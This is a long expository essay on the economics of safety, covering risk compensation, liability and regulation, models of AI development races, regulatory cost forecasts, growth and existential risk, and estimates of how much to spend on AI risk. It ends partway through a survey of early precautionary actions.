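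Starting with the 1968 models, American cars had to have seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse in a crash. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that these rules had not reduced deaths, because drivers who felt safer took more risks, a response called risk compensation. He used trends from 1947 to 1965 to predict how many people would have died without the rules, and the actual total was about the same. Fewer car occupants died than he predicted, but more pedestrians did.

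Some compensation is plausible, but cancelling the whole benefit would take a lot of it. The number of deaths is

deaths = crashes × deaths per crash

If seat belts cut deaths per crash by 40% and drivers have 10% more crashes, deaths among people in cars still fall by 34% (0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66). Crashes would have to rise by two thirds to cancel the reduction in deaths. But seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so 10% more crashes would mean about 10% more pedestrian deaths.

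Later studies have mostly contradicted Peltzman's strong claim. Leon Robertson compared cars built before and after the rules and found fewer deaths among people in the newer cars, with no increase in pedestrian deaths caused by those cars. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that had passed seat belt laws at different times. They found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated, and no significant evidence that belted drivers put others in more danger.

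Drivers seem to compensate more for safety improvements they can feel. When a Munich taxi company fitted anti-lock brakes to some of its cars, those cars had about as many accidents as the rest, and observers found that their drivers took more risks. Drivers can't feel a collapsible steering column, so they have little reason to respond to it. In a more extreme case, Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found that racing drivers crashed more often as their cars became safer, but injuries still fell.

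### When the first failure is the last

People learn most from failures that happen often, leave survivors, are easy to see and have a cause investigators can trace. Airlines run nearly 40 million flights a year, most accidents kill nobody, and flight recorders show what happened. Leaded petrol, by contrast, did its damage slowly, and nobody could trace one child's low test score to exhaust fumes.

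Rare failures provide little evidence to learn from. After n successes in a row, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A new aircraft model that completes a million flights safely could still have a crash rate of about three per million. To be equally confident from the record alone that a catastrophe has no more than a 1% chance of happening each year, people would need about 300 years without one.

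If the first failure would kill everyone, people have to learn from near misses. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, examines near misses in the American military's handling of nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a faulty circuit set off the wrong signal, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing war had started. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them. Sagan found that military organisations often hid such incidents or took them as proof that the safeguards worked, and he concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better than the Berkeley group's.

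## When do companies invest enough in safety?

Finding out why an accident happened prevents the next one only if someone, usually a company, pays to fix the problem. Economists use a simple model to work out how much a company should spend on safety and when it will spend too little.

### How much safety is enough?

Spending on safety usually brings smaller and smaller returns. From society's point of view, a company should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only one more dollar of expected harm, meaning the harm an accident would do multiplied by its probability. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes the total cost to society as

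x + p(x)h

where x is spending on safety, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm. The best x makes this total as small as possible.

Take a hypothetical chemical plant where an accident would do $100 million of harm. If the company spends nothing on safety, the probability of an accident is 10%, and each million dollars it spends cuts the remaining probability by about 63%. In millions, p(x) = 0.1·e^(−x), so the total cost is

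x + 100 × 0.1·e^(−x) = x + 10·e^(−x)

At the best point, a little more spending saves exactly as much expected harm as it costs:

10·e^(−x) = 1, so x = ln 10 ≈ 2.3

Society does best if the company spends $2.3 million, which leaves a 1% risk. Halving that risk would cost another $0.7 million but reduce expected harm by only $0.5 million. So some accidents will happen even when companies spend the right amount.

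Now suppose the company can lose at most $20 million, because that is all it is worth. Its owners will minimise a different total:

x + 20 × 0.1·e^(−x) = x + 2·e^(−x)

2·e^(−x) = 1, so x = ln 2 ≈ 0.7

They spend $0.7 million and leave a 5% risk, even if they know exactly how dangerous the plant is, because four fifths of the harm would fall on other people. The table shows the same calculation for companies of different sizes, in millions of dollars.

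| Most the company can lose | Safety spending | Risk of accident | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 1% | 3.3 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 2% | 3.6 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 5% | 5.7 |
| 10 or less | 0 | 10% | 10.0 |

### When liability fails

The law can make companies pay for the harm they do. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Shavell shows that either rule leads a company to spend the right amount on safety if it can pay in full, victims always sue, and courts make no mistakes.

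Economists call a company's inability to pay in full for an accident the judgment-proof problem. A negligence rule can reduce it. Suppose the chemical company is worth $40 million and courts expect it to spend $2.3 million on safety. Under strict liability it would spend $1.4 million. Under the negligence rule it would spend the full $2.3 million, because that frees it from liability, while spending less would cost it at least $2.4 million on average, including what it might have to pay after an accident. The $20 million company would still spend less than courts expect, because that would cost it only $1.7 million on average.

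The negligence rule also has drawbacks. Courts must work out how much care was appropriate, which may require detailed knowledge of the industry. And a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so its prices leave out that harm and people buy too much of what it makes.

Liability also fails when harm is spread thinly over many people, because suing may cost each of them more than they lost. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident that would cost a victim $100 is certain to happen unless the injurer spends $1 on precautions, which would cut the probability to 1%. Suing would cost the victim $200, so nobody sues and the injurer doesn't take the precautions. If victims always sued, the injurer would take them, and the average total cost of precautions, harm and lawsuits would fall from $100 to $4. But making lawsuits easier isn't always an improvement, since by several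 estimates the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for each dollar a victim receives.

A third difficulty is proving the cause. Courts have traditionally held a company liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a town would normally have 100 cases of a cancer and a factory's fumes add 40. The chance that the factory caused any particular case is 40 out of 140, or 29%, so the factory pays nothing. If the fumes added 120 cases, the chance would be 55% and the factory would have to pay for all 220, including the 100 it didn't cause. Courts have sometimes made companies pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm instead. If the factory paid 29% of the damages in all 140 cases, it would pay the equivalent of full damages for about 40 cases, the number it caused.

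All three problems weaken a company's reasons to be careful. In the chemical plant example, a company that could pay $100 million but had only a 20% chance of having to do so would expect to pay $20 million after an accident, so it would spend $0.7 million on safety, the same as the company worth only $20 million.

Liability was poorly suited to leaded petrol and asbestos, because nobody could show which children lead had harmed, and asbestos diseases appeared decades after exposure. Companies made proof even harder by deliberately casting doubt on the evidence.

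### When regulation does better

Regulators can require precautions before anyone gets hurt, so they don't depend on victims suing or companies being able to pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches on four points:

- whether companies or regulators know more about the risk
- whether companies could pay for all the harm they might do
- whether victims would be likely to sue
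- how much each system costs to run

Companies usually know more than regulators about their own equipment and what it would cost to change, which favours liability over regulation. But a government agency may know more about slow effects on health, because no single company has much reason to pay for the research. In a working paper, Shavell (1983) concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment generally need direct regulation, while liability should be the main control on accidents that usually end in an ordinary lawsuit.

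Regulators make mistakes too, so it often helps to have both liability and regulation. Suppose regulators wrongly think that an accident at the chemical plant would do $50 million of harm, and so require every such plant to spend $1.6 million on safety. The $20 million company has to raise its spending from $0.7 million to $1.6 million, which cuts its risk of an accident from 5% to 2%. A company that can pay for the full $100 million of harm still spends $2.3 million, because it remains liable. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) reaches the same general conclusion, that neither approach is always better and using both is usually best.

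### Insurers and customers

Insurance can make companies more careful if insurers can see what precautions they take. In the simplest case, an insurer that inspects the chemical plant will charge a premium equal to the expected harm. If the plant spends $2.3 million on safety, the premium is $1 million, and spending less would raise the premium by more than it saved. If insurers can't see the precautions, a fully insured company has little reason to take any, so insurers usually cover only part of its losses. The Soviet Union went further and banned liability insurance. Shavell argues that governments have no good reason to interfere in this market, at least when companies can pay for the harm they do.

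A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause will often prefer to go uninsured. Without insurance, the $20 million company would pay an average of $1.7 million for safety and losses, while full insurance and proper precautions would cost it $3.3 million. Insurance would make it safer only if the law required it to buy full cover, as many countries require drivers to insure against injuring others. The American fire insurers who paid for electrical testing in the 1890s didn't face this difficulty, because they covered damage that building owners would otherwise have suffered themselves.

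Customers can also reward safety. Suppose a water heater costs $500 to make and has a 1% chance of bursting and doing $10,000 of damage to the buyer's house. A $30 valve would cut the chance to 0.1%. Including expected damage, the heater costs its owner $600 without the valve and $540 with it. Buyers who understand this will choose the safer heater, and manufacturers will fit the valve even if no law requires it.

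If buyers know how often heaters burst in general but can't tell which ones have the safety valve, a manufacturer can leave it out and charge $30 less than its competitors. Shavell finds that companies in this situation take no precautions unless they are liable for the damage. Customers put even less pressure on companies to make a product safe when it mostly harms strangers, as leaded petrol did.

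### Why rivals cut safety

Precautions can also cost time, and sometimes a company that finishes second gets very little. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this for teams racing to develop the first very powerful AI. It also applies to other technologies where arriving first is a large advantage. They assume that:

- n teams compete, and each has a level of capability drawn at random between 0 and μ.
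- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
- The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, which they call enmity, runs from 0 to 1.

A high μ means that skill decides the race, while a low μ means that a team can gain a lot by taking risks.

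The easiest case to solve is the one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams choose the same s, and then one cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s·e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its project is now more likely to end in disaster if it does. It has no reason to change its safety level when the gain and the loss are equal:

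ε·s·e/μ = ε/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning anyway, so it has less to lose by gambling. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
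| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous in this example. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and how much skill matters.

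Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk either. If each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters a great deal (μ is 10), the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The race leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff when every team's capability is known. With two teams and the numbers above, each can expect 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. Neither team can raise its payoff to 0.5 by being careful on its own, because the other would then be more likely to win.

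In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the only penalty for a careless team is the disaster itself. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes another penalty, which is that customers may find out that a developer has ignored safety and refuse to use its products. Suppose two developers share a market in proportion to their speed, and ignoring safety makes one 1.5 times as fast. Its share rises from 50% to 60%, but falls to zero if customers find out. If the chance of that is more than about 17%, ignoring safety lowers the developer's expected share, even before counting any other penalty. This calculation leaves out the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first, both of which would make ignoring safety more tempting.

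How much a company invests in safety also depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes in its main model that the risk falls on the developer who skipped the precautions. If the danger is great enough, that developer has a selfish reason to be careful, so a race doesn't always need a regulator. This assumption fits a rocket that explodes on its own launch pad better than a disaster that harms everyone.

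*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human participants, supports the idea that people who are losing in a race take more risks. But the participants were playing a game, with much less at stake than a real company and no regulator to answer to.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed recent estimate. In its scenario, three companies race from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that made all three slow down to the pace that is best for them as a group would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If one company slowed down alone, its rivals would slow only part of the way to that pace, and the risk would fall much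 less.

Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75%, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose to go that fast. The calculation therefore suggests that a common rule could make a large difference if the scenario is roughly right, but it isn't evidence for the scenario itself.

Gan also finds that if companies all published their discoveries immediately, they would slow to the common pace without a rule, because none could get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information, since knowing how good a rival is differs from having the same technology. But Gan describes a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh that counts against that warning, because hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace. In Armstrong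 and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can't use what they learn about each other to keep an agreement. Their warning about too much information therefore seems less reliable than their warning about rivalry.

### Do rules cost as much as people fear?

A rule that binds every competitor stops them from undercutting each other on safety, but companies often say that complying would be ruinously expensive. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' forecasts with later estimates of actual costs for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high by more than about 25% for 14 rules and too low by more than about 25% for three.

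One reason is that companies found cheaper methods. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), an earlier version of the study covering 25 rules, describes how a process for removing vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, from plastic came onto the market within a year of the rule that limited workers' exposure. Power stations had expected their equipment for removing sulphur dioxide to catch 80–85% of the gas, but it typically caught about 95%. Officials feared that a limit on a pesticide in meat would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers adapted and had to destroy only three.

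The other main reason, which is less encouraging, is that total cost depends on the number of units as well as the cost of each, and forecasters often got the number wrong. If they expect 100 factories to spend $200,000 each on filters but only 50 obey the rule, the total is $10 million instead of $20 million. Each filter cost what they expected, but the air is dirtier than they promised. Spending on a 1976 rule for coke ovens fell short of the forecast mainly because many companies didn't fully comply. Harrington and colleagues found that for rules from the EPA and the American workplace safety agency, forecasts of unit cost were too low about as often as they were too high. The clear exception was rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, which regularly cost less per unit than expected.

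Later reviews mostly point the same way. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, brings several of them together:

| Review | Too high | Accurate or unclear | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 28 rules | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| US budget office (2005), 40 rules | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| United Kingdom (2006), 8 rules | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| European Union (2006), 5 rules | 4 | 1 | 0 |

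The reviews overlap, since the American budget office took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. Industry forecasts were worse. In a 1997 study of 12 rules, they were always too high, and in 11 cases more than double the actual cost. Companies have a motive to exaggerate, but they may also overestimate because they don't look for cheaper methods until they have to.

Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues that these counts don't prove regulators are biased. If most rules turn out slightly cheaper than average and a few turn out far more expensive, forecasts that are right on average will still be too high most of the time. Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is misleading too. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million and regulators forecast $100 million, the forecast is either twice the actual cost or two thirds of it. The average ratio is then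 1.33, even though the forecast is right on average. Simpson tested 18 rules in a way that avoids both problems and found no significant bias. But the forecasts ranged from a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times as much, and with so few cases and so much variation, he could easily have missed a moderate bias.

More recent studies draw cautious conclusions. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reviews 34 comparisons and finds a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examines 13 EPA rules and finds that companies complied with ten of them in ways the agency hadn't expected. For example, the agency expected railways to meet a pollution limit by rebuilding most of their long-distance locomotives, but they rebuilt only 6%. After four case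 studies of the agency's rules, EPA economists said they had too little evidence to draw broad conclusions about its forecasts.

Some rules have cost far more than regulators expected. The worst case in Morgenstern's review is an American rule that requires fuel companies to use biofuels. Companies can buy credits instead, and in 2013 the price of these credits rose as much as 1,400% above the EPA's cost estimate. The agency had counted on advanced biofuels that the industry wasn't ready to produce. According to Fraas and colleagues, it had also expected petrol to become almost twice as expensive as ethanol by 2022, but the two prices stayed close. Regulators also underestimated the cost of two small rules, a ban on the pesticide aldicarb and a rule on powered work platforms. A rule requiring an extra brake light on cars cost about twice the forecast, according to Harrington and colleagues,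 who left it out of their count because it concerned road safety.

In the chemical plant example, overestimating the cost of safety does limited damage. A regulator who thought precautions cost twice as much as they do would require $1.6 million of spending instead of $2.3 million. The risk would be 2% instead of 1%, and the total cost to society would rise by only $0.3 million. Letting the $20 million company decide for itself would add $2.4 million, so an exaggerated forecast is much more harmful if it leads the government not to regulate.

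## Do richer societies buy more safety?

Richer societies can afford more safety, so economic growth might eventually solve many of the problems it causes. Economists have tested this idea mainly on pollution.

### Pollution and income

The environmental Kuznets curve is the claim that pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer. Economists named it after Simon Kuznets, who had suggested the same pattern for inequality. In 1995 Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger compared readings from air and river monitoring stations around the world with each country's income per person. Most of the pollutants rose with income at first and then fell, usually before income reached $8,000 in 1985 dollars. Sulphur dioxide in city air peaked at an income of about $4,000, and smoke at about $6,000. Grossman and Krueger thought pollution fell mainly because richer citizens demand stricter rules,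 and they warned that the pattern was not inevitable.

The curve fits best for pollutants that harm people near the source and are fairly cheap to control. A 1992 World Bank study found that unsafe drinking water became less common as income rose, with no initial increase, while household rubbish and carbon dioxide emissions per person kept growing. Many rich countries have since cut their carbon dioxide emissions, but the world as a whole has not.

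Even for air pollution, the evidence is weaker than it first looked. In 2002 William Harbaugh, Arik Levinson and David Wilson repeated the estimates with corrected and extended data, and found that the shape of the curve depended heavily on which cities and years they included. Some critics suspect that rich countries get cleaner by moving dirty factories abroad, which the last countries to get rich couldn't do. Levinson later found that cleaner production methods explained most of the fall in pollution from American factories, and that moving production abroad explained only a small part.

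The curve also gives little indication of how long a society will take to deal with a new hazard. The United States took 61 years to remove nearly all the lead from petrol, although it was among the richest countries in the world throughout that time.

### Why life becomes more valuable

*Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) gives a more general reason to expect richer people to choose safety. As people consume more, each extra unit of consumption adds less to their well-being, while an extra year of life adds more because their lives are better.

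Suppose a person's well-being in a year is u(c) = 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption and a life at c = 1 is only just worth living. A small increase in consumption adds u′(c) = 1/c² per unit, and an extra year of life adds u(c). Dividing one by the other gives the amount of consumption that a year of life is worth:

u/u′ = (1 − 1/c) × c² = c² − c

| Consumption | Well-being | Value of a year of life | Value ÷ consumption | Risk of death worth taking to double consumption |
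|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 12 | 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.875 | 56 | 7 | 7% |
| 16 | 0.9375 | 240 | 15 | 3% |

When consumption doubles from 2 to 4, a year of life becomes six times as valuable. The last column shows the largest immediate risk of death a person would accept to double their consumption for life. At c = 2, this risk p satisfies (1 − p) × 0.75 = 0.5, so p is one third. Richer people accept much smaller risks for the same proportional gain. If new technologies keep bringing both growth and danger, a society with these preferences should eventually slow its growth, and in some of Jones's cases the best rate of consumption growth falls to zero.

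The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists often describe with a number, γ. When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls by half if γ is 1 and by three quarters if γ is 2, as in the table. With γ below 1, well-being can rise without limit, and the value of life eventually grows only in proportion to consumption.

Jones later applied the same reasoning to AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) and found that fairly large extinction risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer. In the example above, someone at c = 16 would accept only a 3% risk to double their consumption, but up to 50% to double their remaining years, if they cared only about themselves. An extension of *The AI Dilemma* finds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy would also grow without advanced AI.

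Some evidence fits the idea that safety is a luxury. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of income spent on health and the sharp growth in research on alternative energy. In the United States, health spending rose from about 5% of GDP in 1960 to about 18% recently, though high prices explain part of that. The evidence is less clear from studies of the value of a statistical life, which is the money people will give up for small cuts in risk, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Jones's argument requires this value to rise by more than 1% for each 1% rise in income. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn found that it rose about 1.5 to 1.7% for each 1% rise in American income between 1940 and 1980, but Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy, comparing many studies from different countries, put the figure at only 0.5 to 0.6%.

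### Can growth make extinction less likely?

Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this idea to existential risk, first alone and later with the Oxford economist Philip Trammell. His early version of *Existential Risk and Growth* examined what happens if a larger economy is a more dangerous one. In the revised model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the yearly chance of catastrophe is

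δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep rather than give up for safety, and δ̄ is a constant. Actual consumption is A × x. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the risk if x stays the same, and halving x cuts the risk to a quarter. So if technology doubles and people spend the whole gain on safety, consumption stays the same and the risk halves.

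In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety, aiming to maximize expected well-being with less weight on later years. While people are poor, extra consumption matters a great deal and the future they could lose is worth less, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the risk rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner begins giving up consumption and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve.

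In their simulation, technology grows by 2% a year and γ is 1.5. The yearly risk is about 0.1% today and starts falling around 2049. In the long run, the planner puts so much into safety that consumption grows by only 0.8% a year, while the yearly risk falls by 0.4% a year. The chance that civilisation survives indefinitely is about 65%. This isn't a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the simulation's numbers partly to match common estimates and partly to make the curve easy to see.

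Faster growth lowers the total risk in this model because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. Jumping forward by ten years today would raise the chance of survival from 65% to about 65.7%. If growth stopped and the risk stayed constant at 0.1% a year, civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000.

### When faster growth is more dangerous

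Several changes to the assumptions weaken or reverse this result. If γ is 1 or less, the planner never spends enough for the total risk to stay finite, so a catastrophe is certain eventually, and faster growth can bring it sooner. If β is no larger than α, people can't reduce the risk without reducing consumption, and extinction is unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero.

Risk may also come from developing new technologies, not just from having them. Suppose the yearly risk from development is proportional to its speed raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time spent on each stage, so the total risk from a stage is multiplied by 2^ζ ÷ 2. That total stays the same if ζ is 1 and doubles if ζ is 2.

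A good planner would respond to the extra danger by spending more on safety. With the simulation's values, once the planner has started this spending, faster growth would lower the total risk as long as ζ was below 5. In the simulation, that start is still more than twenty years away, and until then faster growth would lower the total risk only if ζ was below 1.

The latest version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), gives more weight to this trade-off. It concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, growing faster makes people both richer and safer. The paper explains that the safest rate can be finite if doing many risky experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous. The business publication 2PM quotes this explanation in *Strategy* (2026), but it goes too far in treating the paper as an argument against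 slowing down almost anything, because the safest rate could be positive and still be lower than the current one.

The basic result also assumes that every technology speeds up together, including those that make people safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves at a fixed pace however fast technology moves, and speeding up technology can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. Institutions and laws may well improve at a roughly fixed pace.

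A targeted slowdown could therefore help even if a general one would not. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that can move computing power from making AI more capable to making it safer. In the main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows unless safety research reduced the risk. Even if the company used all its computing power for safety research, it would need at least 17 months to meet the regulator's limit. If the research were half as productive, the company would need about 34 months, more than the 30 that Gan allows before a rival might catch up. Nobody has measured how productive this research is.

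According to a *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to the 2020 version because it assumed that consumption causes existential risk, while the worst risks plausibly come from technology. The newer model makes technology the cause, so his objection, as he stated it, no longer applies. But the model still assumes that giving up enough consumption will make any technology safe, which is much more plausible for a chemical plant than for a new weapon.

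War is another difficulty. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of the first version, one reader argued that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. The model leaves this out because it has a single planner who decides for everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or even overturn their conclusion.

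### Moving research to safer technology

People can also choose which technologies to develop first. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous, models this choice for clean and dirty technology. In the model, scientists work on whichever pays more. The more advanced technology has a larger market, and improving it by a given percentage adds more output. The less advanced technology's product sells for a higher price. But if clean and dirty energy are good substitutes, buyers won't pay much more for clean energy, so scientists keep working on dirty technology when it starts out ahead. Its lead then grows, which gives them even more reason to stay with it.

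When scientists have equal chances of success in both fields, the reward for clean research compared with dirty research is roughly

(clean productivity ÷ dirty productivity)^k

where k is larger the more easily one can replace the other. One of the paper's settings makes k equal to 4/3. If clean technology is half as productive, clean research then pays only 40% as much as dirty research. A subsidy that multiplied the reward by a little more than 2.5 would persuade the scientists to switch.

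Suppose the scientists then improved clean technology by 5% a year while dirty technology did not improve. Clean technology would catch up in about 14 years, and the government could then end the subsidy without the scientists going back to dirty technology. If the government first waited ten years while dirty technology improved by 5% a year, catching up would then take about 24 years. Acemoglu and his colleagues recommend a carbon tax as well as the subsidy, because dirty energy keeps doing harm in the meantime.

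A temporary push is enough only if clean energy is a good substitute for dirty energy. If it can replace dirty energy only partly, a growing economy keeps using more of both, and the government has to keep intervening. Evidence from the car industry supports the main idea. Aghion and colleagues found in 2016 that firms developed more clean technology when fuel prices were higher, and that firms with a history of dirty inventions tended to keep making them. The fall in solar prices after years of subsidies is also consistent with it.

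The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, describes a similar imbalance in AI and biotechnology. Companies can sell a more capable product, while much of the benefit of better safeguards goes to rivals and future generations. A temporary subsidy may not be enough here. Solar panels can replace a coal plant and earn money on their own, but a method for detecting engineered viruses doesn't replace the technology used to make them.

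### How much would AI safety be worth?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of a statistical life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American income of about $85,000 a year. His baseline assumes that:

- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, ten years from now.
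- Unlimited spending could eliminate half of that risk.
- Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the part that spending can remove.
- Future generations count for nothing.

In the model, the best amount for the United States to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If spending could eliminate only a fifth of the risk, the best amount would be 5.9%. Counting one future generation raises the best amount to 29.5%. Over 10 million runs with different assumptions, Jones gets an average of 8.1%, but in a third of them the best amount is zero, because the risk is tiny or the spending hardly reduces it.

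These answers look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, while reducing the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The problem seems to be that Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but values a life at 180 times one year's consumption, without converting between the two. With consistent units, the best amount to spend in the baseline would be zero, since even the first dollar would bring only about 40 cents of benefit.

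A simpler calculation still supports substantial spending if the risk is somewhat higher. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced everyone's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. Under Jones's assumptions about effectiveness, the spending would achieve this if the initial risk were above about 2.5%. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though the survey didn't limit the risk to the next ten years. Giving future generations some weight would lower the 2.5% threshold.

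### What people actually spend

Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk. He said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that people spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risks of all kinds. That is about 0.03% of what Jones recommends spending on AI risk in the United States alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think Ord's estimate greatly understates the real effort, because it leaves out work that also reduces the risk of smaller disasters, and the income people give up when governments restrict dangerous technology. But even if the true total were 50 times larger, it would be less than 2% of Jones's figure.

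In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the planner spends nothing on safety until about 2049, so low spending before then isn't necessarily a mistake in their model. They call this initial period of zero spending a potentially unappealing feature, and it disappears if the first dollars spent on safety are very effective. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should already be spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even by the ordinary cost-benefit standards that governments apply to other policies.

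Rich societies will pay a great deal for safety in an emergency. The United States lost economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in responding to COVID-19, which Jones says posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Yet Congress provided almost none of the money the White House requested in 2021 to prepare for future pandemics, though the request came to at most about 0.04% of GDP a year.

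## Can a danger be removed before it does harm?

Preparing for a danger often costs less than responding to an emergency, but it means spending money to prevent a harm that nobody has seen yet, based on a prediction that may be wrong.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described why early action is hard. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, General Motors could have chosen a different petrol additive in 1921, but fifty years later refineries and tens of millions of cars depended on lead.

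Suppose chemists bring out 50 new products, one of which will be harmful, and nobody can tell which. Making a product safe at the start costs $1 million. Waiting until the harm appears costs $100 million, including the harm itself. Making all 50 safe costs $50 million, half as much as waiting. But if only one product in 200 is harmful, making all 200 safe costs $200 million, twice as much as waiting. Early action therefore saves the most money when people can narrow down which products might be harmful.

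Collingridge's advice relied less on prediction. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and building many small plants rather than a few huge ones, so that people could still change course once they knew more.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is real but less serious than it sounds, because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, chemists may not fully understand a new factory process, but they can predict fairly well what will happen to the mercury it releases. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also finds that societies have managed risks better when engineers could build precautions into a small number of sites, such as nuclear plants, or when the danger came from research rather than products already in wide use. They have done worse when the harm arose in a new way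 or depended on how people would behave.

### A search for people who acted early

AI Impacts wanted precedents for preparing for advanced AI, so it looked for people who had acted at least a decade before an expected danger. For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), one researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 cases and rated them on seven criteria, with these weights:

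| What raised a case's score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Acting many years ahead | 20 |
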